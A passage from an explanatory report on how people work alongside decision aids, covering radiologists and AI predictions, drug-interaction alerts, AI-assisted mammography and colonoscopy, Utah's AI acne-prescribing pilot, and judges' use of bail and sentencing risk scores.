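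Neglect alone cannot make anyone worse off when $d$ is 1. A radiologist who underweights good evidence moves in the right direction but not far enough. Double counting is more dangerous because it can push them in the wrong direction. For example, suppose that 20% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 30%. The AI has noticed the same shadow and puts it at 40%. If the AI has seen nothing else, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But 40% is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as an independent opinion will see it as further evidence of disease. With the estimated values of $b$ and $d$, the radiologist moves up to 38%.

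That small shift can change what happens to the patient. The radiologists' decisions implied that they typically considered a missed abnormality about twice as bad as a false alarm, so follow-up is worth recommending when the probability is above one in three. A patient who would have gone home at 30% therefore has more tests at 38%, because the radiologist and the AI both saw the same shadow. In the real data, radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

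The researchers sorted cases by how double counting would affect the radiologist's estimate, then measured what happened when the radiologist could see the AI's prediction.

| Predicted effect of double counting | Share of cases | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and no further than it should go | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, but too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
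| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighting each change by its share of cases gives a net loss of about 0.2 points, close to the average effect of zero. The AI gave a large benefit in a quarter of cases, but small losses in the other three-quarters cancelled it out. These groups depend on a statistical model that the researchers had not specified in advance, but rival models without double counting failed to predict the losses.

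As with the fact-checkers, reduced effort was not the main problem. Radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI's predictions, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. An employer following the formal models of effort crowd-out would change the pay, which would not have helped here.

#### Whether a system should offer an opinion in doubtful cases

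In this experiment, the AI's opinion made radiologists perform worse in doubtful cases, which are the cases where people usually want a system with judgment. A hospital could respond with a fixed rule that displays the AI's prediction only when it is close to 0% or 100%. Agarwal and colleagues go further and calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction, a form of selective automation.

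Hiding uncertain predictions has its own risks. In the flight-simulator experiment, students missed many events because they took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, and a doctor might take a blank screen to mean that the scan was normal. The display would have to show that the AI had looked at the scan and was unsure, though people could misread that message too.

Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which displaying the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the displayed certainty was very high. The radiologists' AI was an academic model from 2019 that used only the X-ray. A newer model that also used the patient's notes would have more information, but more of its evidence would overlap with the doctor's, so double counting might do more damage even as the advice improved.

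Explaining the AI's reasoning is a popular remedy, but its results are mixed. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured its effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no difference and two found that explanations made things worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to lose accuracy when the AI was wrong. Clinicians may find a wrong diagnosis more persuasive when it comes with a fluent argument.

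In an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring proposes training AI systems to concentrate on information that the human is not already using. Such a system might score lower when tested alone, but doctors could correctly treat its opinion as independent. They would probably still give it too little weight, so they would lose some of the benefit, but their diagnoses would not get worse.

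## Clinical systems in routine use

In routine use, unlike in trials with planted errors, a system may be right for months, and the doctor using it has other patients waiting. Evidence from routine use is harder to interpret because hospitals seldom assign doctors or patients at random, but it covers years of work on real patients. It also covers fixed rules, which hospitals have long used to catch dangerous prescriptions and which the planted-error trials left out.

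### An alert that all but blocked the order

Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Ordering software can apply a fixed rule that shows an alert whenever a doctor orders either drug for a patient taking the other. The hospital must decide how easily the doctor can override the alert. A soft stop lets the doctor place the order anyway, while a hard stop blocks it.

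Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested an alert just short of a hard stop on 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. A random half saw a pop-up saying that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get round it by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by telephoning the pharmacist. For the other half, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber, as was usual at the hospitals.

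Clinicians who met the near-block dropped the order (did not re-enter it within ten minutes) after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the other group. At the lower rate, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111, so the block accounted for about 85 of the dropped orders. It also delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after six months. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four patients came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that denying it to half of the clinicians looked unethical.

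Strom and colleagues didn't measure bleeding, so their results don't show whether changing 85 orders was worth four delays. But the delays show how a rigid rule does harm. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, and some, such as certain patients with HIV, need the combination. The designers built in an exception for one legitimate reason to prescribe both drugs, but doctors with any other reason had to contact a pharmacist.

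The trial compared an alert that doctors couldn't dismiss with the usual arrangement, a telephone call from a pharmacist, rather than with an alert they could dismiss. The effect of a call made more than ten minutes after the order would not have counted, so the results may understate how useful the pharmacists were. A companion trial, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues' *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), compared two on-screen alerts about ordering warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. The alert that required a response was no better than a passive one at changing what clinicians ordered.

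In both trials the software applied a fixed rule and had no discretion. The trials varied how hard it was for people to override the rule. Neither trial tested a system that reads the patient's notes and blocks the order only when it finds no good reason for the combination. Such a system might have prevented the four patients' delays, or it might have let through orders that the block stopped.

### How often doctors dismiss alerts

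Doctors usually override alerts when they can. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and put the rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, reported that clinicians at one Canadian hospital overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

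Many of these overrides are correct. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug named in the patient's record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already been given the drug that set off the alert, often after the allergy was recorded.

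Worryingly, the override rate hardly depended on the danger. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason from the menu. In principle, a supervisor can learn where a fixed rule fails and focus elsewhere. These doctors seem to have learned that the rule nearly always fails and stopped reading its alerts. So a fixed rule can also weaken supervision, in this case because supervisors trust it too little rather than too much.

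Masud and colleagues think the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, because the patients had probably tolerated the drug before. A second fixed rule, such as "don't alert if the patient has had this drug since the allergy was recorded", would suppress most of these alerts without an AI system.

A hospital in Shanghai checks prescriptions with rule-based software that uses several degrees of firmness at once. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024.

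| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The pattern fits the results of Strom's trial, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random, and different problems trigger mandatory alerts and reminders. The numbers also depend heavily on how pharmacists write the rules. In April 2024 they revised the dose limits of one nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11. Flagged prescriptions for it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, and the spray accounted for 37% of all prescriptions the system stopped that year. Before the revision, the software had passed nearly all such prescriptions as correct.

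Pharmacists reviewed about 1% of the flagged prescriptions. When a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the prescription went through automatically. A hospital could truthfully call this pharmacist oversight, but 30 seconds leaves hardly any time to look up the patient.

It is doubtful whether computerised prescribing alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would follow the advice given. The odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts targeted fell by 14%, but the margin of error runs from a 44% fall to a 34% rise. Death rates were 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, a difference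 that chance could explain. Prescribing is much easier to count than harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that all the studies of passive alerts in its review reported good results, but none was randomised.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening has a longer record of software advising an expert on every case. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. US regulators approved it in the late 1990s on the theory that a second look by software would catch cancers that a tired radiologist had missed.

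Joshua Fenton and colleagues tested the theory in 2007 with records of 222,135 women at 43 US sites, seven of which adopted the software during the study. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after those sites adopted it, according to NEJM Clinician. That is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, an increase of almost a third. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but the rate of cancer detection did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN.

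*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) examined more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The software improved no measure of accuracy (Kaiser Permanente Washington, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). Radiologists who had worked both with and without it found a smaller share of the cancers when they used it (England and Jiang, *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, 2015). Defenders of the software could attribute the earlier results to early versions that radiologists were still getting used to, but this study looked at the technology after it had become routine.

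The last comparison is the most troubling because it involves the same radiologists in both settings. Complacency would explain the result, since a radiologist who sees no mark on an image may look less hard at it, just as the students in the flight simulator missed events that their aid did not flag. But the radiologists may have read images from different kinds of patients in the two settings, and no one can tell from screening records where they were looking.

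Both studies compared a single reader using the software with a single reader working without it. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so the software could replace one of them. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. The same kind of tool can therefore be good enough to replace a second radiologist even if the results are disappointing when it is added to a single one.

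### Letting AI decide how many people look

In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

| Arrangement | Who reads each mammogram | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided detection | One radiologist, usually | Where to place marks |
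| Standard double reading | Two radiologists | Nothing |
| MASAI | One radiologist or two | How many radiologists, and where to place marks |

Under the fixed rule of standard double reading, two readers examine every woman's images, however clear or doubtful they are. MASAI replaced this rule with tightly limited discretion, in which the AI assessed each case and assigned it to one reader or two. The AI could never clear a woman by itself, and radiologists still decided whom to call back. Few large trials of any kind come so close to comparing a fixed rule with limited discretion.

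*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), reported the final results in January 2026. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's final screening. There would be more of these if single readers were missing tumours that a second reader would have caught. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

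That works out to about 82 cancers against 93. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, although ecancer reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, improved more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports, so the AI did not cause the extra false alarms that Fenton had found with older software. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, whose title is wrong about the main result. That reduction implies that roughly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader.

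The sensitivity figures and interval cancers together imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer in the following two years. Some of the other 65 may be tumours that would have surfaced later, in which case finding them early is a benefit. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to have an aggressive or advanced cancer diagnosed in those two years, which is encouraging, but longer follow-up is needed to determine how much the extra detection benefits patients.

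MASAI is good evidence that giving an AI system some discretion need not make the people around it careless. A radiologist reading alone could infer that the AI had rated the case low-risk, which could encourage complacency, but the system's other effects made up for any that set in. However, the trial both let the AI allocate readers and showed them the AI's marks, so the marks may have prevented harm that the allocation alone would have caused. Radiologists in a closely watched trial may also stay more alert than they would after years of routine use.

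### Whether endoscopists lose their skill

Colonoscopy is a convenient setting for studying deskilling because endoscopists do the same procedure many times and hospitals track a standard quality measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyze the live video and highlight possible growths.

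Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, colonoscopies were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI after the tool was introduced with those done before.

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma detection rate |
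|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

HMP Global Learning Network reports figures that amount to a fall of 6 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, republished in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had not expected such a large drop, especially as everyone involved had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They saw the drop at several centres and in most of the endoscopists.

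The study makes effort crowd-out an unlikely explanation, because the endoscopists found less even in colonoscopies with the AI off. But three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The endoscopists may instead have fallen into a habit of waiting for the AI's highlight, which a reminder or a few weeks of practice could correct. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves spoke of "a genuine change in behavior".

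#### Objections to the Polish study

The weak point is the comparison between two periods, because nothing ensures that patients from one season are comparable to those from the season before. Assignment by date only makes the colonoscopies with and without AI comparable after the tool arrived. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers acknowledge that something other than AI may have influenced the findings.

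A heavier workload is one possible explanation for the fall in detection. The 648 colonoscopies counted in the later period were only those done without AI. If about half of all colonoscopies in that period used AI, the total was around 1,300, compared with 795 in the earlier period. Busier endoscopists may withdraw the scope faster and miss more. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never adopted AI, which would have shown how much detection changed for other reasons.

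If the result is real, it also affects how to interpret earlier randomised trials, which found that AI raises adenoma detection. The Polish researchers point out that regular exposure to AI may have made the endoscopists in those trials worse at detecting adenomas without it. For example, endoscopists might find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have ever used AI, and after some months of using it, in 28% with AI and 22% without. A trial at that point would show a gain of 6 percentage points from AI, even though the detection rate with AI was the same as before it was introduced.

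#### A longer study from Japan

Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and spread patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports results for 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study continued to improve when working without AI, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Both groups found more adenomas with AI than without it.

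An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". It is reassuring about experts, since the strong endoscopists improved over three years, a far longer period than the Polish study's three months. It is weaker evidence about beginners. One would normally expect weaker endoscopists to improve over three years of practice, so their lack of improvement could mean that AI did them no harm or that it slowed their learning. Every endoscopist at the centre could work with AI, so there was no comparison group learning without it.

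In February 2026, Okumura's team replied to a letter urging caution. They maintained that detection had held up with no evidence of deskilling, but agreed that only large, long-term studies could settle the question. They added that the real test is whether fewer patients develop or die of cancer, and that measuring that would take more centres and many more years.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish researchers studied endoscopists right after a sudden switch to a new tool, while the Japanese endoscopists had years to adapt. Either way, the harm depends on how often endoscopists must work without the AI. If they lose 6 points without it and have it for half of their patients, patients as a group benefit only if the AI adds more than 6 points over the endoscopists' original level for that half. A hospital that always has the AI running would hardly notice the loss until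 the system failed.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

The prescribing software that could block an order followed fixed rules, and the AI in MASAI decided only how many radiologists would read a mammogram. In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system issue prescriptions itself. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new state pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

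Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions is a fairly pure example of limited discretion, because the AI weighs each patient's case but can choose only from a short list of drugs. Physician oversight loosens in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterward. Beyond 500 patients, they check a weekly sample.

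Heavy checking at the start makes sense because nobody yet knows how the system behaves with real patients, but the early stages can reliably reveal only common mistakes. An AI that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of making none in its first 100, and one that errs once in 500 cases has about the same chance of making none in its first 500. These odds assume that the physicians notice every error. If a long run of sensible prescriptions makes them complacent, a clean record will partly reflect their inattention. Planting some wrong prescriptions among those they review would measure how often they miss errors.

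The list of drugs probably protects patients more than the review does. The worst likely mistake with a skin cream is an irritating or useless treatment, or a missed condition that only looked like acne. With so few options, though, a questionnaire and fixed rules might prescribe about as well as the AI, and the pilot has no arm that tests this. The pilot does not appear to have published any outcomes by early December 2026. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* confirms that the AI is already prescribing for some patients in Utah.

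## Court records of how judges use risk scores

Utah's acne pilot lets an AI system make decisions within narrow bounds. American courts have long left the discretion to a judge, who can overrule the rating a fixed formula gives each defendant. Court records can therefore show whether people improve on a fixed rule when they override it, and how an official recommendation affects the person who will be blamed for a bad decision. They reveal little about discretion exercised by a machine.

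### From a score to a decision

A risk score usually comes from a checklist. Its developers search old court records for facts that predict reoffending, such as youth or earlier convictions, and give each fact a number of points. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions show to bail judges. Its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags some defendants as likely to be violent. A second formula, set by each jurisdiction, turns these ratings into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail. Two counties can therefore give identical defendants the same scores but opposite recommendations.

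Officials use their judgment when they choose that second formula, and the judge uses judgment again when deciding the case. A bail judge sets the conditions for release before trial, mainly considering whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime in the meantime. A sentencing judge can also consider blame and rehabilitation. A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner before the sentence ends. The reasons for overriding a recommendation can differ between these stages. A bail judge who does so either disputes the prediction or tolerates a different level of risk, but a sentencing judge may believe the prediction and still think it shouldn't determine the punishment.

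### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for some people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The scores covered those with no violent record for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of this group out of jail and prison. If a defendant scored low enough, the judge's form had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could ignore the recommendation, and in more than half of these cases they did not give the defendant an alternative punishment.

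*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the score did influence sentences. But defendants with higher scores received longer sentences than before, and the two changes cancelled out.

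This reshuffling did not detectably reduce crime, as it should have if judges had learned something new about risk from the scores. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants in Virginia with those the policy did not cover, before and after it began. Estimates in their *Online Appendix* (2023) show incarceration rising by 1.0 percentage points and new felony convictions within three years rising by 0.8. Both changes could be due to chance, but the state had hoped for decreases. A simulation that Stevenson and Doleac cite had suggested that using an algorithm for bail could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Judges in Virginia also seemed to use the scores less over time. *Judging Risk*, a law review article that also looks at Virginia, describes such inconsistent use as a common problem with these tools.

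Age explains much of the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Courts that are reluctant to lock up young people can't get the full benefit of a tool that relies heavily on age.

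The tool also wasn't very accurate. When a randomly chosen person who reoffended was compared with one who didn't, the reoffender had the higher risk score 58% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and its figure was 59%. A more sophisticated system would therefore have been little more accurate using the same records, which weakens the case for replacing this particular rule with machine judgment.

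Some of the judges' departures from the score were harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score and guideline sentence. Introducing the scores did not noticeably widen the racial gap in sentences across the state, but it did in the courts that responded most to the recommendations, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants.

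#### What full compliance would have done

The form recommended an alternative for low-risk defendants without specifying exactly which one, and gave no instruction for the rest. Stevenson and Doleac therefore simulated several versions of obedience to estimate what would have happened if judges had simply followed the form. The table shows the estimated effect of each version on eligible defendants. In the last column, a sentence without jail counts as two weeks.

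| Sentencing policy | Chance of incarceration | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide, with the score as advice (actual) | +1 point | +4% |
| No jail for any low-risk defendant | −19 points | −40% |
| Low-risk defendants get no jail if the guidelines said jail, and 12 months if they said prison | −7 points | −12% |
| As above, and high-risk defendants get the average sentence for their score and guideline | +5 points | −20% |
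| No jail for any low-risk defendant, and high-risk defendants get the average | −7 points | −51% |

The 5-point rise is probably an artefact. An average sentence is rarely zero, so this version jails high-risk defendants whom a real judge would have spared. The journal version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) concludes that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young defendants' sentences. In the 2019 version, the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15.

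Judges' overrides therefore kept Virginia from reducing imprisonment as much as it wanted, but they also protected young people from harsher sentences based on their age. Someone who thinks youth should reduce a sentence will count that protection as a success, even though it makes the judges look like poor forecasters.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Virginia's reconviction figures cover everyone sentenced, including those who spent the three years in prison. Comparing a bail judge's choices with an algorithm's is harder because of the selection problem, meaning that a detained defendant has no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside.

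Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or commit a crime, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80, but the judge released only 70 of those people. Of those 70, 9 misbehaved. The judge detained the other 10, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 11% (9 in 80), if all 10 would have behaved, to 24% (19 in 80), if none would have, so the algorithm could do much better or much worse than the judge.

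*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows how little we can learn from the raw records. In its data, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the missing outcomes are assumed to be the best or worst possible.

Their solution uses the court's rota. Defendants come before whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work the same shifts see similar people. Some judges release almost everyone with a low score, and their records reveal nearly all the outcomes for that group. Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, and extend the line to the point where every defendant in the group goes home. They repeat this for many score cut-offs, which gives an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate. For each judge $j$ they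 can then calculate

$$\Delta_j = M_j - A(r_j),$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, $r_j$ is the share released, and $A(r_j)$ is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate if it released the same share. A positive number means that the judge did worse. Equal release rates are important because a very strict judge could otherwise look skilful just by releasing only the safest defendants.

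### Bail judges who overruled the algorithm

The records come from a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a checklist that the city had developed and tested on its own defendants. Judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so they didn't have the Virginia judges' reasons for ignoring a good prediction.

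Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

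Oddly, the estimates imply that the defendants judges detained would have been less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13 cases per 100 defendants overall. Releasing everyone would have produced an estimated 14.7 cases per 100, so the 17 detained defendants in each 100 would have added only about 1.5 cases, a rate of 9%. Judges who react to misleading signals could produce such a result, but the estimate depends on extending a line past most of the data, and within the margin of error the rate among detained defendants could be as high as 20%. The main finding depends less on this extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's record, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

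The researchers also checked whether the judges were pursuing some other aim. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Among people with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, but these judges tended to be more accurate. A trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the others did badly.

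#### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information outside the checklist. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also paid too much attention to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, although that arrest was not evidence about those defendants.

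These comparisons describe a more loosely defined group than the top 10%. The data are too noisy to classify individual judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues call a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm is below 90%. A judge who was 80% likely to have done worse could therefore count as high-skill.

Courts would also struggle to pick good judges from their CVs. Experience, politics and legal training made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the better group, but with about eight characteristics tested, one such result could be due to chance. Past performance was more informative. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second. A court could therefore give more freedom to judges with good records, but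 it would have to solve the selection problem before grading them.

### A randomised trial that points the other way

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges the PSA in some cases and withheld it in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't. They required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and their error rate didn't change. Errors included requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it and releasing someone without bail who then misbehaved.

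The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range in which its errors must lie. The algorithm would have made more errors than the judge for violent crime, and it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often for every type of misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic city, however, the algorithm did better than most of the judges.

Much of the conflict comes from the cut-off. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and judges required it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm by its own recommendations, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted their algorithm to match each judge's release rate. The same algorithm can do worse than judges in the first comparison and better in the second. Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released without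 bail.

| Who decides | People given cash bail | Of these, would have offended | Needless bail | Offenders released without bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Algorithm, own cut-off | 36 | 13 | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Algorithm, judge's rate | 25 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

This algorithm is slightly better than the judge at ranking defendants by risk, but its designers set the cut-off too low. A county could fix this by moving the cut-off, without giving anyone more discretion.

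Dane County's judges decided at a hearing, while those in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided beforehand from a written report. The city's checklist was designed for local defendants, whereas the PSA uses the same scoring everywhere. The Dane County analysis needs fewer assumptions because the researchers controlled who saw the score, but it covers only about 40% of the trial's cases and can't show exactly how the algorithm would have performed.

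Whether judges did better than the algorithm also depends on how bad it is to require cash bail needlessly, compared with not requiring it from someone who then commits a violent crime or misses court. For violent crime, judges clearly did better if the needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these values, the data don't show which did better.

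Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested something closer to machine discretion by giving the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and asking it to weigh the risks of release against needless incarceration. It recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did and made more errors overall. They didn't compare it directly with the checklist, and the model is now old. It also had only the checklist's facts, which left little room for judgment.

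#### The same score in Utah

In a randomised trial in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues found that judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, so the PSA is not inherently harsher than judges. The 9,855 cases included only each person's first arrest during the study. Judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers had access to the same files.

Showing judges the PSA raised the share of defendants they released without cash bail from 18.3% to 23.6%. Among those for whom the PSA recommended such a release, the share rose from about 20% to 28%, so judges still rejected most of these recommendations. The published figures imply that 16.3% of all defendants were rearrested within two years when the judge had not seen the PSA and 17.1% when the judge had, a difference that chance could easily explain.

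*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on bail, sentencing and parole and concludes that risk-assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The effects can differ between groups, though. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis by Imai's group, found signs that the PSA made judges in Dane County more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with high-risk men.

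### Recommendations as cover

Judges may follow a recommendation even if it contains no new information. Kentucky's bail judges already saw a risk rating of low, moderate or high for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail if the rating was low or moderate. The state did not change how it calculated risk.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, before and after the change. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase may have come from the policy also requiring judges to consider the ratings, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation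 itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk line.

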